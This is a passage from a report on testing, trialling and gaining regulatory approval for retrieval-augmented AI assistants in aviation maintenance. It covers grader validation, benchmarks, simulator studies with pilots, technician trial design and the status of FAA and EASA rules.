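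An automated grader is usually a language model that scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. *RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025) presents a testing system that uses models both to write questions and to grade answers. The team applied it to documents on military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering, with 500 questions for each, but not to aviation documents.

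The grader, GPT-4o-mini, was tested on 500 pairs of sentences from news headlines, image captions and online forums. People had already rated how similar the sentences in each pair were. After some tuning of its prompt, the model's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.894 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs in the same order. Simple embedding similarity reached 0.622.

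The figure of 0.894 is a correlation between the grader's scores and people's ratings of how similar everyday sentences are, so it does not mean that the grader agreed with people on 89.4% of answers. A grader that scored every answer 0.2 points too high could still have a perfect correlation. Judging whether two sentences are similar is also different from judging whether a maintenance answer is correct.

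The grader's prompt includes an example in which the reference sentence reports ten rockets, the answer reports eight, and the score is 0.7 out of 1. That score is reasonable for similarity, since the rest of the sentence matches. But a grader given this example could score "31 N·m" similarly when the manual requires 28, and the wrong value could pass if the pass mark were 0.7.

The same grader often gave answers lower scores for containing too much detail. Gao and colleagues used GPT-5 to identify the reasons for imperfect scores, and it found excessive detail in 71.3% of all 1,500 answers, fabricated facts in 6.1%, and conflicts with the retrieved text in 8.3%. An average score from this grader would be a poor measure of safety, because in maintenance an extra sentence of accurate background may be harmless, while a single wrong digit can damage a part.

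People checked GPT-5's explanations for 30 of the answers and found no mistakes. By the calculation above, the true mistake rate could still be as high as about 9.5%.

Gao and colleagues also checked a second grader, which assesses whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. On 500 general-knowledge questions, its correlation with human labels was 0.752 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.700 with GPT-4o-mini, the model they chose for the rest of the work. The grader rated 97–99% of the system-generated questions for the three subjects as answerable, but this result is partly circular because the system had already discarded questions that the same grader rejected. For two sets of questions written by people, the figures were only 62% and 74%. The paper does not establish how much of the gap comes from poor questions and how much from the grader's mistakes.

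They also tested whether models do better on questions they wrote themselves. Three models each wrote 500 questions and answered all three sets, and only one got its best correctness score on its own questions. This is mildly reassuring about using one model to both write and answer the questions. It does not show that model-written questions are as hard as those people write, because models wrote all three sets while reading the target passage.

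A grader can also work for one model and fail for another. In *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Shen (2026) tested a check that links each sentence of an answer to retrieved passages with similar embeddings. An answer with more links should be better supported. The test used 5,767 answers from six older models, and people had marked every unsupported statement in those answers.

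For the three Llama-2 models, supported answers scored slightly higher on average, as expected. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, unsupported answers scored higher. One GPT-4 answer about cleaning a keyboard contained unsupported material but received the maximum score because its wording closely followed the passages. The reversal for GPT-4 is uncertain because only 4.4% of its answers were unsupported, or roughly six of the 146 in the test portion. The check was weak overall, since it would score a supported answer above an unsupported one only about 56% of the time.

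An operator should validate a grader on answers from its own system. Two technicians can grade a few hundred answers independently, and the tester can add copies with deliberate errors, such as a changed digit, a missing warning or a value for another aircraft. The tester should then report the share of serious errors the grader misses. If the grader misses 20% of them at random and finds none in 400 questions, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 0.94% instead of 0.75%. If it misses every changed digit, adding more questions will not reveal that kind of error.

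As with checks on live answers, an ordinary program should compare the values and part numbers, and the language model should judge the explanation around them. People should review every answer that the program or the model flags, along with a random sample of those that passed. Tests with people are still needed to find out whether a technician would notice a wrong answer.

### What CAMB and PilotBench measure

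Published benchmarks can help an operator shortlist models, but most measure only part of what a retrieval system does. CAMB, the aircraft maintenance benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, has seven tasks and includes 7,969 multiple-choice questions. These were the best results among the language models:

| Task | Best score (out of 100) | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering multiple-choice questions | 68.87 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct |
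| Translating maintenance English into Chinese | 71.12 | Kimi-K2 |
| Naming the aircraft system at fault | 84 | Kimi-K2 |
| Assigning text to the right chapter | 94.94 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct |
| Matching faults with manual descriptions | 86.92 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| Answering open questions | 61.88 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct |
| Proposing the next likely cause of a fault | 58 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct |

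The matching task has three wrong pairs for every right one, so a program that always answered "no match" would score 75. If the models were tested on the same mix, eight of the 13 scored below that baseline. The fault-cause task has only 50 cases.

Results also varied by aircraft. The best multiple-choice model scored 82.45% on the mechanical systems of the Airbus A320, but no model reached 60% on the Hawker 800XP business jet. An operator of less common aircraft should not rely on the overall score.

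Zhang and colleagues tested eight embedding models separately. On multiple-choice questions, the models scored 28–32%, little better than guessing among four options. They did much better at retrieving relevant text, where the best scored 71.52 out of 100 on nDCG@10. The retrieval test was easier than a real search in one respect, because the researchers had added the reference answers to the collection.

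*PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different skill, predicting a light aircraft's next position and attitude from its recent flight data. It covered 41 language models and 708 flight segments from two types of aircraft. Among the language models, Qwen3-32B had the lowest average error, 9.54, while a specialised forecasting program reached 7.01. The paper gives no unit for these errors. A smaller comparison with different prompts gave errors of 11.28–13.59 for the language models, and errors were highest during climb and approach.

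PilotBench combines accuracy and instruction-following into one score, which can hide a severe failure in one of them. QVQ-72B-Preview scored 63.85 out of 100, with an average error of only 9.73, even though it filled in the required fields just 2.7% of the time. The benchmark uses no manuals or retrieval, so it doesn't test whether a model can find or follow approved data.

The models in CAMB date from September 2024 to July 2025, and those PilotBench lists are from about the same period. Their scores are therefore a weak guide to the models an operator could choose in late 2026. The Pre-Flight test has newer results, including 82.7% for GPT-5.5 in June 2026, but its questions cover ground operations and rules, so the rise from 68.87% does not measure progress on maintenance.

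CAMB's multiple-choice test, PilotBench and Pre-Flight all measure what a model can do without a document store. AeroEngQA comes closer to testing a whole system, because one version of Llama 3 had to search for the relevant text before answering. Its accuracy was similar to that of models that received the right text directly. But the store held only passages from the test questions, so there were few wrong passages to rule out. The search could be harder in a maintenance store, which may contain a dozen instructions for nearly identical pumps.

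An operator can separate these effects by running its own questions three times, first without documents, then with the right passages supplied by hand, and finally with the complete system. The first run measures what the model already knows, and the second measures how well it uses the right evidence. If the second run scores 97% and the third 92%, the search causes about five more wrong answers per 100 questions, and a model with more aviation knowledge would not be the right fix.

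## Trials with pilots, technicians and engineers

An assistant can pass every test in the previous section and still make maintenance less safe, because those tests measure the quality of its answers and not how people use them. After a month of correct answers, a technician may stop opening the cited page and miss a wrong one. A technician who enters the wrong serial number gets an answer that is correct for a different aircraft. Rewording a question several times can take longer than searching the manual. A technician may also stop doubting a value because the assistant states it confidently.

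Automation bias, which psychologists have long studied, is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. According to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people skip independent checks more often when they are mentally busy, as a technician is shortly before a departure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines the related term overreliance as relying on a language model beyond what it can do, for example by accepting a wrong answer.

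### The LISA experiment

In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues compared two cockpit assistants by testing them with 23 volunteer pilots in a flight simulator. One was LISA (Lightweight Interaction and Storytelling Archive), an alerting system the researchers built from reports of past accidents and near-accidents. It reads the aircraft's position, speed, attitude and engine instruments from the simulator and gives short written and spoken warnings without being asked.

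The other assistant was a language model, Claude 3 Opus, with a document store that held the aircraft's manuals, instructional videos, and information on runways and airspace. Pilots could type a question or ask it aloud. A fixed prompt gave the model the aircraft type and the two airports, but the model had no live flight data. The researchers encouraged pilots to use their assistant but did not require them to.

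Every pilot flew alone in a simulated Beech G36, a light aircraft, from Telluride in the mountains of Colorado. The aircraft was at its maximum weight and the temperature was 39 °C, so it performed only as well as it would at about 14,000 feet on a standard day. Both scenarios closely followed real accidents.

In the first scenario, the engine had partly failed before take-off. The only sign was an engine-speed reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of the normal 2,650 to 2,700. The pilot had to notice this and reject the take-off.

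In the second scenario, the aircraft had no fault. A light wind favoured runway 09, which slopes uphill towards a canyon, but taking off in the other direction was safer. The 419-page handbook required the flaps to be up in these conditions, whereas most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended. Pilots had two attempts to reach 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains.

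| Result | Language model with retrieval (11 pilots) | LISA (probably 10 pilots) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: took off with the failing engine | 11 (100%) | 2 (20%) |
| Scenario 2: crashed without reaching 14,500 feet | 7 (64%) | 0 |

All 11 pilots with the language model crashed in the first scenario. The paper gives only percentages for LISA. That leaves 12 of the 23 pilots, but the reported success rate of 80% would not be a whole number of pilots in a group of 12. It would fit eight out of ten, and the group may have been smaller because the researchers left out pilots who refused to fly in the conditions. With groups of this size, the gaps in both scenarios are very unlikely to be due to chance.

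Seven of the 11 pilots crashed in the second scenario, but the language model's answers contributed to only two of those crashes. Nine pilots did not use the model, which Arnold and colleagues attribute to frustration and loss of trust, and five of them crashed. The other two used it and crashed after receiving wrong advice about the flaps. The model had applied what is true of most training aircraft to the G36.

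The handbook was in the document store, so either the search missed the right page or the model did not follow it. The paper does not establish which. The advice also matched what most of the pilots already believed, so it could remove a pilot's justified doubts.

### Content, timing or the need to ask

In the first scenario, better documents would probably not have saved the pilots with the language model. A pilot who asks what the engine speed should be at take-off already suspects the gauge. The model did not have the gauge reading and could only respond to questions, so even perfect answers might have come too late.

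The content of the messages mattered more in the second scenario, because a correct answer about the flaps would have removed one cause of the two crashes. But LISA also warned pilots about the runway, gave them the best climb speed and reminded them to raise the landing gear, each at the relevant moment. LISA differed from the language model in its data, timing and message length, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

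Separating them would take more groups. One could receive LISA's warnings only on request, and another could use a language model that has live flight data and gives warnings without being asked. A third group should fly with no assistant. Without that group, we don't know whether the language model left pilots worse off overall than they would have been alone.

The scenarios also favoured LISA, because both came from known accidents and LISA works from accident reports. The study included no uneventful flights, so it does not show how often LISA would give a false warning. A maintenance assistant works at a slower pace, but the flap answers are still relevant, because a technician asking about a torque value may also be trying to confirm a wrong guess.

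### LeRAAT: a demonstration without measured benefits

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that connects GPT-4o to a simulated Airbus A320neo and gives it live data. When a warning appears or the pilot asks a question, a program collects the flight data, the aircraft's warning messages, the weather and the runways at nearby airports. It then retrieves the ten most similar passages from the manuals and other documents and sends everything to the model, whose answer appears in a window in the cockpit.

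The assistant therefore combines retrieval with LISA's ability to start without being asked a question. But its automatic mode depends on the aircraft's warnings, so it would not start for a fault like the one at Telluride, which was visible only on a gauge.

Three professional pilots tried the assistant in two scenarios. In one, fuel was unbalanced between the wing tanks on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. The assistant identified a possible leak and ranked the airports where the aircraft could land. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in bad weather, and the assistant advised the pilot to continue the landing because more systems might fail on a longer flight.

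The pilots liked how the system brought together information about diversion airports. They all wanted to speak to it instead of typing, and they asked for more information about runway directions and temporary notices.

These sessions showed that the parts work together and that the model can produce relevant advice in a simulator. They did not measure how often the advice was right or whether it reduced pilot errors. The paper says that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not, but it gives no times. There were only three pilots, and they chose for themselves whether to follow the advice, so the difference could easily reflect their experience. A pilot can also reach a wrong decision quickly. Schlichting and colleagues announced a larger quantitative study with pilots of private and other light aircraft.

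### User ratings and the NASA document study

In *RAG in the Aerospace Domain*, Petniunas, Iturra-Bocaz and Galuscakova (2026) built a web-based assistant that retrieves from more than 10,000 NASA technical documents and mission lessons-learned reports. They compared open LLaMA models with OpenAI's models, using automatic scores and studies with technical and non-technical users. The abstract describes retrieval as effective for both groups but gives no participant numbers, error rates or times.

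Non-technical users can help to show whether the interface is easy to understand. Their approval is poor evidence of accuracy, because people who don't know the subject cannot easily tell when an answer leaves out a condition. In *Engineering RAG Systems for Real-World Applications* (2025), 100 participants assessed five assistants outside aviation on qualities such as ease of use, relevance and transparency. Such assessments can identify a confusing screen, but they don't measure how many people would act on a wrong answer.

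Users' ratings of an assistant can also reflect their own performance. In the LISA experiment, pilots who flew better tended to give their assistant higher scores. One pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice, crashed, and gave it the lowest score because it had not prevented the accident.

### Response times on local hardware

An assistant used in a hangar may lack a reliable connection, and an operator may not want to send its documents to an outside company. Rasaq, Siddula and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Deployed Generative Language-Based Retrieval for Aerospace Asset Health Management*, ran a complete retrieval system on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with 8 GB of memory. Its document store held 50 FAA airworthiness directives and some manufacturers' documents.

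Memory limited the choice of model. Larger models such as Mistral 7B made the device unstable, so the team used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which needed about 3 GB. They also ran the system on a laptop with a 16 GB graphics card.

| Question | Jetson | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| How to resolve ignition of fibreglass insulation | 40.64 s | 7.63 s |
| Total cost for the affected aircraft | 4.29 s | 8.54 s |
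| Root cause of a loss of DC power | 9.55 s | 9.47 s |
| Cause of a seat back rotating backwards | 5.81 s | 8.00 s |
| What to do about the seat back | 5.57 s | 3.55 s |
| A smoke message in the air recirculation system | 7.06 s | 4.01 s |

The Jetson was faster on two of the six questions, possibly because the laptop's answers to them were longer. Rasaq and colleagues attribute the 40-second answer to long retrieved passages, which slowed both the reranker and the model. The Cessna 172 system took about 17 seconds on a basic processor, longer than most of these runs. Waits this long are acceptable when the alternative is several minutes of searching, but not in a cockpit emergency. A delay of seconds is acceptable in *Hand by Hand* (2025), a prototype for training pilots, only because its tasks are not urgent.

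The slowest answer, from the Jetson, was also the least reliable. The directive requires operators to rework or replace air ducts within six years, as the laptop's answer correctly stated. The Jetson's answer was instead to protect and reroute wiring, because the model had mixed in actions from related directives. Its answer about the seat back included reorienting a retaining pin but left out the inspection and the 30-day deadline, both of which were in the laptop's answer.

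On average, the retrieved directives supported 83% of the statements in an answer. This figure does not account for omissions such as the missing deadline. The study had no user trial, so we don't know whether a technician would have noticed that the wiring instruction belonged to another directive.

### Do people check the source?

The best available experiment on cited answers comes from outside aviation. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people recruited online ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. They randomly assigned each person to get answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some people saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw citations to pages chosen at random from other people's questions.

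People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy, even when the citations were random. Relevant citations raised trust more than random ones, but five citations had no more effect than one. Participants checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and more than half of the people who saw citations never checked any.

In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. The researchers did not assign people to check, so people may just have checked answers they already doubted. They also measured trust rather than mistakes, and the participants had little to lose from a wrong answer. Technicians, who must work from the approved page, may check far more often. Still, the result is a reason not to count citations as a safeguard until a trial shows that technicians open them.

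Aviation has stronger evidence about recommendations. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots to choose diversion airports in an A320 simulator. All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with weather, runway and fuel information, and the researchers divided them into four groups that received different help from the system.

In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, which was sensible except that many other aircraft would also divert there. The system did not consider traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the table.

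| Help from the system | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Highlighted limitations, before and during the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights before the emergency, recommendations during it | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations during the emergency only | 6 of 8 |

Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant. The size of that increase is very uncertain because each group had eight pilots, and the 95% interval for the relative risk runs from just under 1 to 39. Recommendations also saved no measurable time in this scenario. In another scenario, an engine failure, all three kinds of help shortened decisions by 85 to 119 seconds on average. A system can therefore save time in one situation and still mislead pilots in another.

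Highlights could also mislead. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, and several pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they judged the runways safe. A maintenance assistant that highlights one line of a table could similarly draw attention away from the footnote.

In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots valued the quick overview of information most, and 17 wanted to know exactly what the system took into account. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center also heard from pilots who wanted to know why a system recommended something and what its limits were, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*. A maintenance assistant should therefore show which aircraft, revision and documents it searched.

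The diversion system was not a language model and cited no documents. The citation experiment used a language model that cited documents, but its participants were members of the public. No published trial appears to have measured how often technicians act on a wrong answer that cites a manual, so an operator has to measure this itself.

### A trial protocol for a maintenance assistant

The trial should compare the assistant with the manual search that technicians use now. Suppose 40 technicians each complete 24 short tasks on a training rig, 12 with the existing manual viewer alone and 12 with both the viewer and the assistant. At ten minutes per task, each person needs four hours, which the tester can split over two days. Half the technicians should start with each method. Some technicians should do each task with one method and others with the other, so that a hard task does not count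 against only one method.

The task card should describe a fault and identify the aircraft but omit the title of the manual task, so that technicians have to word their own questions. Jo's trial only partly tested this because its ten technicians already knew the title.

Of the assistant's 12 responses to each technician, nine could be correct, two wrong and one a refusal. This error rate is much higher than an operator should accept in service, but at a realistic rate most technicians would never see a wrong answer. The first few answers should be correct so that the technicians can develop trust, as Zhang and colleagues arranged in their diversion study. The tester should tell everyone beforehand that the assistant can be wrong, but not how often.

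The wrong answers should require different kinds of checking, as in these examples with the invented pump values:

| Seeded response, for a modified aircraft | How a technician could detect the error |
|---|---|
| "40 N·m", citing the current page, which gives 28 | Open the cited page |
| "25 N·m", citing the current page for unmodified aircraft | Compare the applicability line with the aircraft |
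| "31 N·m", citing revision 14 | Check the revision, or open the current manual |
| Steps for removing the pump without the warning to release pressure | Read the task from its beginning |

A few technicians should try the tasks before the main trial. In the diversion study, four pilots in a planning group said they would not take a passenger with a heart attack to Casablanca, so the researchers expected others to resist that recommendation. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had only the table. A maintenance error is easier to define because it can be checked against the approved data, but the tester still needs to know whether it looks plausible to technicians.

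Half the tasks under each method should have a tight deadline, based on the times in this first run, and an interruption such as a call about the departure. Each technician should meet one wrong answer under pressure and one without it. The tester should record four outcomes:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the technician rejects or corrects the wrong answer before using it, and whether they opened the source |
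| Task error | An engineer grades the finished work by severity without knowing which method the technician used |
| Workload | A short questionnaire after each group of tasks, plus the time taken to respond to a signal light during the work |
| Time | From reading the card to finishing the task, including checks and any return to manual search |

The signal light is there because people do not always report their workload accurately. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) note this weakness of questionnaires in *AdaptiveCoPilot*, and instead measured brain activity with a sensor in a study of eight licensed pilots doing simulated preflight checks. A hangar trial probably doesn't need such a sensor, but their comparisons are more useful. They tested guidance that adapted to the pilot's workload against a baseline and against guidance that varied at random. The random version helps to show whether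 the adaptation itself made a difference. An operator could similarly include a version of the assistant that only opens the approved page, to find out whether written answers bring any benefit.

If 40 technicians each receive two wrong answers, they have 80 chances in total to detect an error. Suppose they detect 36 of 40 errors without time pressure and 24 of 40 with it. The overall detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 65–83% if the results are independent, but the 60% rate under time pressure matters more for work done shortly before departure.

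The detection rate can then be combined with the error rate from the test set. If w is the share of answers that are wrong and d is the share of wrong answers that technicians detect:

share of tasks affected by an undetected wrong answer = w · (1 − d)

The example system gives 38.5 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. Of these, 9.6 would go undetected at a detection rate of 75%, and 15.4 at 60%. This assumes that the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the system's own. The tester should add the mistakes technicians make after a correct answer to these totals.

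Manual search also leads to errors, but probably too few for this trial to measure well. At five errors per 1,000 tasks, the 480 manual-search tasks would produce only two or three. The trial can therefore show a large difference between the methods, but not that they are equally safe. Audits of past maintenance work could give a better estimate of the error rate with manual search.

Before the first session, the operator should write down the lowest acceptable rate of detecting wrong answers under pressure and the number of serious task errors that would end the trial. After the last session, the tester should go through every wrong answer with the technicians so that none of them returns to work believing an incorrect value, such as the torque of 31 N·m.

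## Obtaining approval and monitoring the system in service

A good trial result applies only to the version and conditions the operator tested. Before approving the assistant for everyday work, a regulator or the operator's own management also needs a reason to expect that it will keep performing well. With conventional aviation software, much of that reason comes from how engineers designed it, but nobody designs the inner workings of a language model in the same sense.

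### Why conventional software assurance fits poorly

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, relies on a process that starts with requirements for the whole aircraft. Engineers use these to derive requirements for each system and each piece of software, and then write the code. They record which requirement each piece of code serves, so a reviewer can trace any line back to its purpose. Tests check each requirement, and coverage measurements show whether there is any code the tests did not run.

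The maintenance assistant's applicability filter suits this method well. The search must exclude passages that do not cover the aircraft. A few lines of code do this, and a tester can check them with a serial number inside the range, one outside it and a blank range.

Conventional software assurance does not suit the language model. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains that training breaks the links between requirements and implementation, because the designer cannot derive a neural network's parameters from a requirement. For example, no parameter in the assistant's model corresponds to the requirement "include every warning". Coverage measurements also lose their meaning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that every input exercises all of a network's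 neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

The FAA separates the model, which it treats as a mathematical function, from the software and hardware that run it. Traditional methods still work for the software and hardware, which is a good reason to put as many of the assistant's safeguards as possible into ordinary code. An engineer can trace and test the applicability filter, the check on torque values and the fixed refusal message without explaining the model.

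EASA has introduced "learning assurance" for the learned part of a system. This is evidence that the developer found and corrected errors in the training process and that the model performs adequately on new data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the developer must document the path from the raw data to the finished model and show that the data suits the intended use. An airline that buys a general-purpose LLM can rarely do this, because it did not choose the training text and may never see it.

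EASA's early guidance concentrates on supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct output. LLMs learn mostly from unlabelled text, and are often then trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. An operator cannot give a full account of this training, so it will usually have to base its case for approval on limiting what the assistant can do and checking its output.

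The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. A retrieval system with a fixed model is learned AI, but its answers change whenever the document controller loads a new manual. The operator should therefore treat the model, prompt, search settings and index as one version and approve them together.

### Office tools, tools for approved work and functions on board

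The evidence an assistant needs depends on how people use its output.

| | Office tool | Tool used to produce approved work | Function on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Drafting a meeting summary | Finding the instruction for replacing a pump | Recommending a cruise altitude to the crew |
| Main control | The organisation's own policy on AI and data | The rules for maintenance, plus checks on the output or qualification of the tool | Certification of the aircraft or its equipment |
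| Who answers for an error | The employee and employer | The technician and the maintenance organisation | The designer for the system's performance, the crew for their own decisions |

The FAA and U.S. Department of Transportation policies on internal use of AI do not authorise maintenance tools, and a supplier that presents either as approval of its product has misread it. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), which had a cancellation date of 23 March 2026, covers only the agency's own employees and contractors. The department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) likewise governs use by its own staff.

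In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) explained when the tools that approved organisations use need qualification, a formal demonstration that people can rely on a tool for a stated purpose. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If staff rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, EASA wants qualification in proportion to the risk. The paper explains EASA's approach and does not create a rule.

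Whether a maintenance lookup assistant's output is verified depends on how the technician uses it. A technician who opens the approved page in the certified viewer and works from it has verified the torque value, but one who copies the value from the assistant's answer onto a task card has relied on the tool. Few people opened the citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, so an operator cannot assume that technicians verify answers just because the screen has a link.

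Even a careful reader who checks the output against the cited page can confirm that the torque is 28 N·m but may not learn that a recent airworthiness directive adds an inspection. For the check to be complete, planning staff must still identify the applicable directives without the assistant.

The approval process is strictest for functions on board the aircraft. The FAA requires the designer to show that the system performs its intended function and that the effects of any failure are acceptable. Engineers assign each function a design assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine-learning components at level A or B.

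### EASA's levels and proposals

EASA classifies AI by the role it leaves to people.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Takes no part in its operation |
| 1 | Helps someone obtain information, analyse it or decide | Makes the decision |
| 2 | Makes decisions or takes actions automatically | Works with the system and oversees it |
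| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | May be remote or absent |

A maintenance lookup assistant belongs to Level 1. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez divides that level into 1A, assistance, and 1B, help with making decisions. A tool that lists pages probably fits 1A, and one that suggests the cause of a fault fits 1B. The level describes the tool's authority, not how dangerous its errors could be, so a Level 1 assistant can still contribute to a serious error. EASA therefore uses the possible effect on safety as a separate criterion.

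EASA's concept papers give developers guidance ahead of formal rules. Issue 2 covered Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. The draft reportedly also covers LLMs, although EASA's announcement does not mention them. In September, EASA still listed LLMs among the emerging technologies for discussion at its annual AI event. Even if the draft does cover LLMs, that alone would not give an operator an accepted way to show that an LLM is safe.

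Binding requirements would come through a separate process, which began with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA wrote it in response to the EU AI Act, which regulates AI across industries according to risk. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the EU must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it writes aviation rules for AI systems that are safety components. Those requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight.

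A tool used in a hangar to find pages may not count as a safety component. But EASA also intends the framework to support AI in other areas of aviation. EASA's rulemaking plan, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the regulation on continuing airworthiness, which governs maintenance organisations, among those EASA expects to amend.

Under the NPA, an organisation would have to define the conditions in which its system works, set measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. EASA told Halldale that certified systems could not learn during operation, and that model updates would have to go through a documented change process. These requirements are generic. A second NPA will connect them to the existing rules for each area, so a maintenance organisation cannot yet know exactly which duties it will have.

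### The FAA's project-by-project approach

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, say that EASA starts with standards and the FAA starts with applications. The FAA applies its existing rules where it can and settles new questions with each applicant in an issue paper, which records how the project will show compliance.

One example is a Collins function that uses a small neural network, in place of a slower calculation, to recommend a cruise altitude. Collins chose it as a low-risk first case at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper with an agreed means of compliance.

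This is only a limited precedent for an LLM. Engineers can compare the small network's output with the calculation it replaces, over the full range of altitudes and weights, but no calculation produces the correct answer to every question a technician might type.

The FAA wrote its roadmap mainly for aircraft systems used in flight, so a hangar assistant is outside its focus. The roadmap discusses LLMs as possible tools for testing software and reviewing compliance documents, and warns that they can produce false material. Companies remain responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance, however they create the evidence. The FAA also rejects human-like descriptions of AI because they make it unclear who is accountable, so an operator should avoid calling its assistant a "digital colleague".

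The roadmap scheduled two draft policies for the end of 2024. One would ask applicants to disclose early that they use AI, and the other would list points to discuss with the FAA. Position papers on specific uses were due in early 2026, and advisory circulars had no date. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no open drafts, but this does not show whether the FAA finished, delayed or dropped these policies.

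Congress may also change the process. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill that would make the FAA publish a plan for improving issue papers. The bill concerns new aircraft such as electric air taxis and was still pending in August.

### What is binding in December 2026

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Existing rules on maintenance data | Binding, whether or not the technician uses AI |
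| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024, with duties that apply in phases |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance from March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance from 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal from 10 November 2025, opened for three months of comments; EASA's responses were still awaited in September 2026 |
| Second EASA proposal | Planned for 2026; still awaited in September |
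| FAA roadmap, Version I | Strategy from July 2024, not a rule |
| FAA draft policies on AI in certification | Planned for late 2024; publication unconfirmed |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft systems | Planned for June 2026; publication unconfirmed |

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported the plan for a second proposal in 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), published on 10 September, gave the status of both proposals that month. The target date for the industry standard comes from *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), an August 2025 presentation. An operator should check the plan, the status and the target date with the issuing bodies before citing them in an application.

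None of these documents provides a ready-made approval for a maintenance lookup assistant, so the practical course is to approach the authority that oversees the maintenance organisation before buying or building much. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical talks and suggests that authorities first ask for the intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, test evidence and monitoring plan.

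### Whether AI needs its own rules

"Technology-neutral" can mean two things. CAE, a training company, describes EASA's NPA as technology-independent because the same framework covers different kinds of AI. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents US manufacturers, goes further in its *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*. It wants regulators to judge the whole system, set the same safety requirements for AI as for any other technology with the same risk, and add new rules only where existing ones leave a gap.

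The case for technology-neutral safety goals is strong. A technician who follows the wrong pump instruction creates the same hazard whether they found it through a language model or a paper index. If language models faced much stricter rules, an operator might keep a keyword search that caused more errors. Neutral rules would also avoid disputes over whether a particular ranking program counts as AI.

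A retrieval-augmented language model needs more evidence than a keyword search, even if the acceptable level of risk is the same. The FAA considers existing software guidance inadequate for learned systems. A keyword search can return the wrong page, but only the language model can write a fluent procedure with one step missing, so an operator needs tests for that failure.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, also told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as other aviation systems, but it argues that systems whose workings nobody can understand or track do not meet them. It warns that such systems may invent solutions without telling the user, and it wants people to keep all decision-making authority. The two associations therefore disagree mainly about whether testing and outside safeguards can make up for a model that nobody can fully explain.

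For the lookup assistant, they can make up for much of it if the model only ranks approved pages. They are much less effective if the model writes the procedure, because each new sentence can fail in a new way. The sensible rule is to set the same safety goal for every search tool and require extra evidence for the kinds of failure that a particular tool introduces.

### A safety argument for a maintenance lookup assistant

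In a safety argument, an operator makes a claim about a system and connects it to evidence. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) requires the safety case for a system that uses AI to include all the associated risks and to allow for uncertainty in any figures.

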